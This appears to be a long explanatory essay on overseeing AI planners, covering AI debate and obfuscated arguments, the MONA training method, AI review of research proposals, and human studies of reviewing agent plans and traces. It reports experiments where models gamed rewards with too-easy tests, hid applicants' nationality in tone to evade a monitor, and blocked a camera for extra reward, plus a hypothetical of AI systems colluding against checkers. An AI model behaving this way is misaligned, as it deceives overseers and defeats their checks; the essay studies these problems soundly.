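Language models could do some of this writing. Banihashemi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, a detailed planning problem in a formal language and a purpose in ordinary English, and asked it to write a coarser version that served the purpose. Some tasks required it to merge alternatives, such as booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb, into "book accommodation". Others required it to merge a sequence, such as entering a username and then a password, into "log in", or to drop a detail such as the view from a hotel room. The researchers checked the results with planning software and human experts. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to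 drop details, but made more when merging alternatives or sequences. It was also better at merging actions than at adjusting the facts that went with them.

More recent models would presumably make fewer mistakes. But Banihashemi and colleagues didn't ask for a refinement mapping or formally verify that the coarse versions were correct, and they leave both tasks to future work. Without a mapping, nobody can list the detailed plans that a coarse action stands for, so nobody can check that all of them are safe. Once a mapping exists, software could use conditions from the theory to verify soundness.

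The purpose a person writes down also determines what the coarse version contains. If the head of the water department asks for a version of the plan that shows the cost and completion date, a language model that does exactly what she asked will leave out the disinfectant and the codes.

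## Using AI systems to find the details that decide the matter

The head of the water department could have a second AI system read the planner's full work order and tell her what she should have asked about. That helps only if she can check its report with much less effort than it would take to plan the repair herself. Researchers have long disagreed about whether people can check the work of a system more capable than they are.

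### Whether checking a plan is easier than making it

Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He discusses "pivotal" acts, which are large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that people would need a machine for such an act only because they can't work out how to do it themselves. The machine's plan must therefore rely on facts they don't know, and without those facts they can't work out everything the plan will do. He concludes that people could not check any pivotal plan first and then safely carry it out. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner. That person could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design uses physics that nobody knew at the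 time.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks practical experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking is much easier than generating. He also dislikes the idea of pivotal acts. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advances in alignment research. People could presumably check those more easily than one enormous plan.

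In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth disagrees with Christiano because of his experience as a buyer. He writes that if he researched a random object in his house thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects the same problem with AI systems that do alignment research for people. An overseer who looks only at water, cost and days is in much the same position as these buyers.

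A commenter had the opposite experience with shopping, and mostly discovered clever features when reading up on popular products. The commenter also said that a product can be worth buying even if a long investigation would reveal ways to improve it. Wentworth agreed that people could test his view, but said it would take a lot of work because someone would have to investigate many different products in depth.

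Part of the dispute is about what the overseer has to check. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. Checking is harder because the author can stick to simple programs, while the checker must handle any program. An overseer can avoid some of this difficulty by sending back any plan she doesn't understand. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out that this doesn't catch plans the overseer confidently misjudges, but thought such cases were rare with a good overseer. They would be more common if the planner's search favoured plans with faults the overseer misses.

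Confirming that a plan has a particular fault is usually much easier than confirming that it has none. An expert might need a month to find a security hole in a program, but anyone can confirm it by watching the attack work. So an overseer who can't check a whole plan may still be able to use a second AI system to look for faults and show them to her.

### How a debate narrows a plan to one detail

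In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game for this purpose. The systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The system that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library function. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live software uses a different version of the library. The judge then only has to find out which version it uses, and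 doesn't need to understand the rest of the code. A debate about the water main could similarly end with the judge checking whether one line of the supply list includes disinfectant.

Suppose the planner divides the claim "this plan is safe" into four smaller claims, which must all be true for the plan to be safe. It then divides each of those into four, and so on for ten rounds. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, claims at the lowest level. An overseer who spent one minute on each would need almost nine years of full-time work. In a debate, the critic picks one of the four claims in each round, and the planner divides only that one. After ten rounds the planner has stated 40 claims, and the overseer judges only the last one the critic picked.

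One judgement can be enough because the critic's goal is to win. If one of the lowest-level claims is false, the critic picks the branch containing it each round until the debate reaches that claim. If all of them are true, every path ends at a true claim and the planner wins. But this works only if the critic can identify which branch contains the fault. A critic that picked branches at random would find a single false claim about once in a million debates.

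The two systems must also remain opponents. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably cooperate even if people set them against each other. In his example, one system designs a dangerous machine and promises half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. The checker accepts because it can verify that the designer will keep the promise. He says human-level systems couldn't make this kind of deal, so the objection applies to far more capable ones.

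### What happened when people debated

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report *Debate update* describes trials, many of them on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

One trick was to make a series of true claims that together gave a false impression, the problem Soares raised about harmless steps. An honest debater who could challenge only one claim at a time had no false claim to challenge. The researchers added a question to every round about whether the claims, taken together, really supported the conclusion. Other debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this in debates between AI systems, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the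 copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute.

Another problem was that a debater could often win by overstating a probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored each debater by how strongly the outcome supported that debater's figure over the other one. If the claim turns out to be false, the outcome counts 200 to 1 against the dishonest debater, because the honest debater gave the claim a 2% chance of being false and the dishonest one gave it only 0.01%.

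They found no solution to one tactic, which they call an *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that both sides know must contain an error, but neither can find it.

Their simplest example uses a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that the number has smaller factors, but finding them would take far too much computation. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without finding the factors. The dishonest debater can also claim that the quick test is wrong somewhere without saying where, so the two positions look much the same to the judge.

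Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool anyone, because it looks so different from the honest one. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and couldn't reliably distinguish these from honest ones. The honest arguments were long too. Two examples already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide correctly.

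They conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a fault in it if there was one. Such an argument has to be short, or robust enough that only many separate errors could make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified this way.

### Why missing concepts make arguments longer

Barnes and Christiano partly blame the difference between an expert's concepts and a layperson's. An expert's concepts allow a compact argument, but to convince a layperson, the expert has to replace each concept with simpler steps. The expert may also trust a concept because of long experience that no series of steps captures. Experts are therefore justified in being 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in a reasonable time.

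*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty in terms of computation. An argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be too long for the system to write out in a form people can judge. For example, if an argument of *n* steps in the planner's concepts takes *n*³ steps in the overseer's, 1,000 steps become a billion. Debate is supposed to avoid writing out all billion steps, but the critic still has to know which of them is wrong, and a fault in the long version may not correspond to anything in the short version that the critic understands.

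This makes debate most useful to an overseer who has the right concepts but too little time, or who has read a summary that omitted something. The head of the water department would understand a missing line in the supply list as soon as someone showed it to her. The head of the waterworks in 1800 would first need a long argument about germs, and a dishonest debater could hide an error in many places in that argument.

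### Letting the critic say "somewhere in here"

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the error. In their debate, a *prover* defends an answer and an *estimator* only gives probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
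3. The prover may say that the estimator's earlier figure was too high or too low. It earns a reward if the estimator's new figures bear this out, and pays a penalty if they point the other way.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with that claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the reward depends on how far the estimator's figure was from the person's verdict.

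If the estimator gives the last claim a probability of 0.7, the prover says that this is too low, and the person finds the claim true, the prover earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the person finds it false, the prover loses 0.7. (The rewards in earlier rounds are scaled down, so that an honest prover can recover its losses once the estimator contradicts itself or a person judges the claim.)

Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into four parts, only one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a one in four chance of being false. The part the prover then picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by a quarter. If the prover hides the false part again in the next round, the estimate is off by only a sixteenth, and after ten rounds by less than one in a million. The prover can gain no more than the amount by which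 the estimates are wrong, so hiding the false part gains it almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that does this well on average while using not much more computation than the prover. The extra computation depends heavily on how many parts the prover makes at a time. For *q* parts, it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and fixed for the July 2026 revision.

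### What an honest planner has to provide

The estimator can also defeat a true claim by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need two assumptions for an honest prover to win. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim its argument could lead to. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts have only a small effect on the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

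The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. To overturn the majority, critics would have to refute a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a mathematical proof, by contrast, one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

Stability makes a very large difference in the tree with four branches and ten rounds. If every claim needs all four of its parts to be true, ρ is 4. If every claim would still hold if any one part failed, ρ is 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds.

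| How each claim depends on its four parts | ρ | Rough number of debates over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All four must be true | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Any one may fail | 2 | 1,024 |

Many safety claims fit the first row, where the search is no better than a random one. The repair is acceptable only if the pipe is clean *and* the department gets its codes back, so an error about either invalidates the case for accepting it. The planner can still provide overlapping evidence for each claim. To show that the pipe is clean, it could provide a water test, a film of the work, the supplier's invoice for the disinfectant and an inspector's report, so that one mistaken item would not change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for software, in which the coder would supply enough tests that the code is probably correct even if no single test is convincing.

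An honest planner that can't provide such evidence loses the debate, and the overseer rejects a good plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish unstable arguments that are true from those that are false. They suggest that future debates might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and leave less precise claims to the estimator.

The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions and doesn't protect the overseer on a particular one. The unsolved problems that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list include systematic errors by human judges and information that debaters might hide in their smaller claims. Systematic errors matter most for coarse concepts, because an overseer who judges the last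 claim in the wrong terms will reward the wrong side every time.

They report that earlier studies, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, found some signs that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate, but those studies did not test the new protocol. Obfuscation is a serious concern in practice because it emerged in Barnes's trials without anyone having designed it into the experiment.

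### Rewarding only steps that the overseer can see the point of

Debate is meant to help the overseer understand the details of the planner's plans. Developers could instead train the planner so that it has no reason to use strategies she can't follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

An AI system that learns by trial and error normally learns to take the action with the highest total of present and future rewards. It may therefore take a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking* if at least two steps are needed to get an undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Under MONA, the system instead chooses the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

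*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Later rewards don't affect the training of this step. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose future value the overseer recognises.

Suppose a planner first writes the checklist for inspecting a repair and then carries out the repair.

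| Checklist | Overseer's approval of the checklist | Score for the repair on that checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Correct but too easy | 7 | 10 | 17 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours the easy checklist, whereas MONA trains the first step on the approval scores alone, so it favours the thorough one. The overseer only has to like the thorough checklist better, even if she doesn't realise that an easy one would let bad work pass.

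### The three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered only a small part of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show much learning.

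In the second environment, the model decided on invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with doubt, then used this difference in tone to decide. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The change did not affect a model trained with MONA, which made decisions about as well as is possible without knowing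 nationality.

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden messages between steps, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring causes them. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the first model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

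The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The system was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the task. A system that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so it could push both in and collect two rewards. The system trained with MONA pushed in only one box. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the system had to look further ahead to do the task well, but within a certain range of looking ahead it still did so without blocking the camera.

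### What MONA prevents and what it costs

In the water example, MONA would probably help more with the valve codes than with the disinfectant. Keeping the codes helps the planner only in later jobs, so a planner trained only on the present step gets no reward for keeping them. Skipping disinfection makes the present step cheaper, so if the overseer rewards low cost and doesn't notice the omission, a planner trained with MONA still gets rewarded for it.

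Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, a model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This seriously restricts plan approval, because submitting a complete plan for one verdict is one very large step. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this training, and a system may have acquired a habit of long-range scheming in some other way.

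The overseer must not base her approval on what happened afterwards. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval score. The model that wrote the summaries learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions. Asking better forecasters can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a summary with a hidden message will lead to a high score, and their forecast would reward the message.

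This rule excludes the best method available to the waterworks head of 1800, who could have tried chlorine in one street and counted the deaths. If she saw no point in chlorine, a planner trained with MONA would not learn to propose it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, using the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant, so a system trained on their approval would have been unlikely to learn it. Almost by definition, systems trained with MONA also earn less measured reward than those trained the ordinary way. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They meant it for later systems whose faults people can no longer reliably detect.

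### How well AI systems judge plans

An overseer with too little time may want an AI reviewer to approve each step for her, or to tell her which of two plans is better. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research agents without a reliable first filter for proposals could multiply flawed methods instead of speeding up science. Research proposals are a useful test case because, like repair plans, they must be judged before they are carried out.

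In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI systems judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

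The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have done so in 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the results were within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it.

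Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this kind of judgement, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs some caution, because Baig and colleagues calculated it by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher. Often no single person had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Agreement also doesn't show that the judgments were correct, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which research was better. Discussion helped people notice simple mistakes, such as having misread a proposal, but it could also have spread errors. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. Both might do better with more time.

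The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, so an overseer may have less of the planner's reasoning to judge it by.

TASTE tests a reviewer's overall preference, which an overseer has to take on trust. It is much weaker evidence of whether the same system can find a missing line in a supply list, which she can check herself. A reviewer with mediocre judgement may still be useful for that. But when it reports no faults, she can't tell whether the plan is good or the reviewer missed something. To estimate how often it misses faults, she could remove the disinfectant from twenty old work orders and count how many of the omissions it catches, although she can only plant faults she already knows about.

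## What happens when people review AI plans

Researchers also test human reviewers by planting faults and counting how many they catch. Reviewers have missed many of them. Missing detail and lack of time may explain some of these failures, but some reviewers may also not have looked for faults, or may have trusted the system so much that they saw no need to.

### Choosing between two plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell in advance which of two plans will help them more. They built an interface, Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models had written two plans for each question. Participants read both and picked the one that looked more helpful, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, using a calculator or a web search. The researchers collected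 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

The study measured helpfulness by how quickly and accurately people answered with each plan, using a statistical model from educational testing to allow for differences in skill. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. People were also poor at judging which plan would help them personally, and did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected. AI judges did little better, with GPT-4o picking the more helpful plan in 59% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs.

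People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and for maths, plans that kept reusing the same words, perhaps because these looked orderly. Such features explained 12–14% of the variation in people's preferences, but about 5% of the variation in how helpful the trivia plans were and none of it for maths. (Shorter trivia plans did help slightly, so that preference wasn't baseless.)

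One trivia question was about the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Nobody could have seen this difference by reading the plans, because it depended on how the search tool would respond. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, and found that most failed because someone carried out a valid step badly. A reviewer could find no fault in any step of such a plan and still misjudge its outcome.

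The results may understate how well people decide whether to approve a plan, because both plans in a pair were usually workable, and choosing between two decent plans can be harder than spotting a dangerous one. They may also overstate it, because nobody had designed these plans to look better than they were.

### Editing the plan and supervising its execution

An overseer might read a plan more critically if she has to work on it herself. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The assistant performed six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. For each task, it wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six initial plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions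 during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

| What participants could change | Appropriate trust in the plan | Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | Tasks carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 3.8 | 54% |
| The actions | 50% | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 3.7 | 56% |

Trust counted as appropriate if a participant trusted a plan that deserved full marks or distrusted one that didn't. Three of the six initial plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all six would have scored 50%. Most people seem to have trusted nearly all of them. Trust was appropriate in only 3–27% of cases for the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group, and in 75–97% for the others.

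This measure is somewhat harsh. Participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and the assistant carried out the flawed credit card plan correctly 78% of the time without help. Many people who trusted that plan were therefore right about the outcome.

Editing improved one plan, which was for two currency exchanges, and made four others worse on average. The assistant had put both exchanges into one step but could take only one action per step, so it always missed one unless somebody split the step. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but only 10–13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both exchanges done. The plan looks complete if it is read as an ordinary to-do list, so to see the fault, a reviewer had to think about how the assistant would turn each step into an action.

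In the Japan task, the initial plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request while carrying it out. It got the task right 6% of the time on its own and 3% of the time when people could edit only the plan. When people could correct its actions, this rose to 22–23%. The plan didn't specify which itinerary to choose, so approving it didn't determine which one the assistant would pick. Similarly, the head of the water department could catch a missing disinfection step if she were asked to confirm each action at the trench, although more than three quarters of the people who could correct the assistant's actions in the Japan task still ended up with a wrong result.

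Involvement also takes effort and time. Participants who worked on both the plan and its execution reported a higher mental load. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a tool for planning together with a coding agent against the agent's built-in planning mode. People spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising plans with the tool and 8.2 minutes with the built-in mode, including the time the agent took to revise them. The extra time doesn't by itself show that they caught more faults.

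Letting people have part of a plan rewritten may also raise their trust without improving their judgement. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Participants' trust averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale when they could have part of a plan rewritten and 3.85 when they could not. On average, they judged 1.38 of two plans correctly with the rewrite option and 1.52 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

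Explanations significantly raised the number of correct judgements, to 1.76. However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and used them to tell participants, before they judged each plan, whether it was correct and what was wrong if it wasn't. The result therefore shows that people can use a correct explanation, but not what they would do with one from a planner that had missed the fault or deliberately left it out.

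### What supervisors stop looking at

Watching an agent can narrow what a person notices, but it can also help them avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance to share the user's data. Participants either used the sites themselves or supervised an AI agent that did so. Supervisors avoided ten of the designs more often than people who used the sites themselves. With boxes ticked in advance, 80% of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33% of the other group. Supervisors avoided two designs less often, and everyone avoided the other four in both conditions.

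Supervisors did better mainly because they were cautious. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even when they hadn't recognised any manipulation. They reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than people who worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said the agent had clicked on an item and added, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

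A reviewer who sees only one plan has the same problem. The head of the water department can examine the proposed route closely and still not learn that another route would have let her own staff reset the valve codes.

### How much of the record to show

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how to present an agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace of each task shows its planned steps, actions and reasons, with screenshots.

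In the first study, people could see the agent's full trace and intervene while it worked. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. All the participants understood what a ticket price was, but many complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

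The second study tested three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished. A *flowchart* showed the main actions in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Average time |
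|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different questions, so question difficulty may explain some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited a sensible website and looked for a price, but not whether it found the price or made one up. The specification could list a guess as an assumption, where a reader was more likely to question it.

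The third study compared the full trace alone with the full trace plus a specification linked to its relevant parts. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the specification and 271 without it. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with or without the specification, and that the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

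People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that its green ticks may have reassured people. A requirement in the specification got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. With so few participants, the true effect on confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large. Many participants redid the task in their own browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

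A clearer layout can't help reviewers find a fault if it leaves out the evidence of it. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared two ways of showing an agent's finished work, as a chat record and as a workflow. In one task, a CV mentioned a fictional place and the agent treated it as a real place in Europe. Reviewers could catch this error only by questioning whether the place was real, and the workflow view gave them little more reason to do so than the chat record did.

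An overseer with coarse concepts mostly has to notice omissions, so it would be useful to know whether people overlook a missing step more easily than an unnecessary one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted both kinds of error in AI-written plans but was not designed to compare them.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on why reviewers miss faults. In the study, 36 people did six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, and they had the full list of requirements. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

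In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far people got in 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect.

| What the participant did | Attempts | Defect fixed |
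|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 | no |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | no |
| Tested for a plausible fault that wasn't there | 5 | no |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 | no |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 | no |
| Recognised and fixed the defect | 26 | yes |
| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 | yes |

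Participants left the defect in place in 43 attempts. In 34 of these, they never produced evidence that could have exposed it, although in 28 of those 34 they did more checking than the task required. A test result is a coarse description of a program. If the only test contains no refunds, correct code and code that ignores refunds give the same result, and repeating the test doesn't distinguish them.

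Most people who missed a defect were still confident in the code. In 79% of the failed attempts, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

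After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised more of the defects. The effect of seeing the agent fail may wear off quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one where the agent had obviously failed, but only one of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This is weak evidence, because those 11 attempts came from six people.

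People fixed 75% of the planted defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the work had been important.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or open a file. These requests can matter even if the finished program is perfect, because a command can delete data and an opened file can expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents about how they handle both the code and the requests.

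About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Similarly, the head of the water department could inspect every metre of new pipe and still approve a request for access to the valve controllers without reading it.

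Developers who were aware of the dangers did not review more carefully either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

Overload may be part of the explanation. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely.

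The survey relied on developers' self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample. It also doesn't show how many of the quick approvals caused harm. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance may be sensible.

### Reports that link decisions to evidence

Software could help by picking out the few decisions a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that drops incomplete entries from its data. That may be reasonable, but it changes which population the results describe, so the user ought to know. The paper's method sorts the record of an agent's work into separate behaviours and links each one to the original passages. A language model then reads the sorted record and reports decisions the user may want to verify.

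They tested eight models on three sets of 100 cases. In one set, they deleted requirements from a program's documentation, and the model had to find behaviour that the remaining text didn't specify. In another, they changed what a program did in ways its existing tests couldn't detect. The last set came from real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. The model saw the record up to the objection and had to find the decision the user objected to.

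On the real sessions, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often when they worked from the sorted record. The best result rose from 55% of the sessions to 61%. Longer sessions were harder for the models, as they are for people. With the original records, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a new version of a program scored higher than the old one, but the comparison was unfair because the two had different search budgets. Codex reported this only when it used the method. These cases are promising, but nobody has yet run a controlled test of whether such reports help people make better decisions. The green ticks in the aquarium study are a reason to run one, since a report that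 looks thorough can also make people more confident in a wrong answer.

Another limit of the real sessions is that the researchers chose decisions users had objected to, so those users must have been able to see what was wrong. A user who had no concept for what an agent was doing would probably not have objected, and her session would not have been included in the test.

### Which causes the studies can separate

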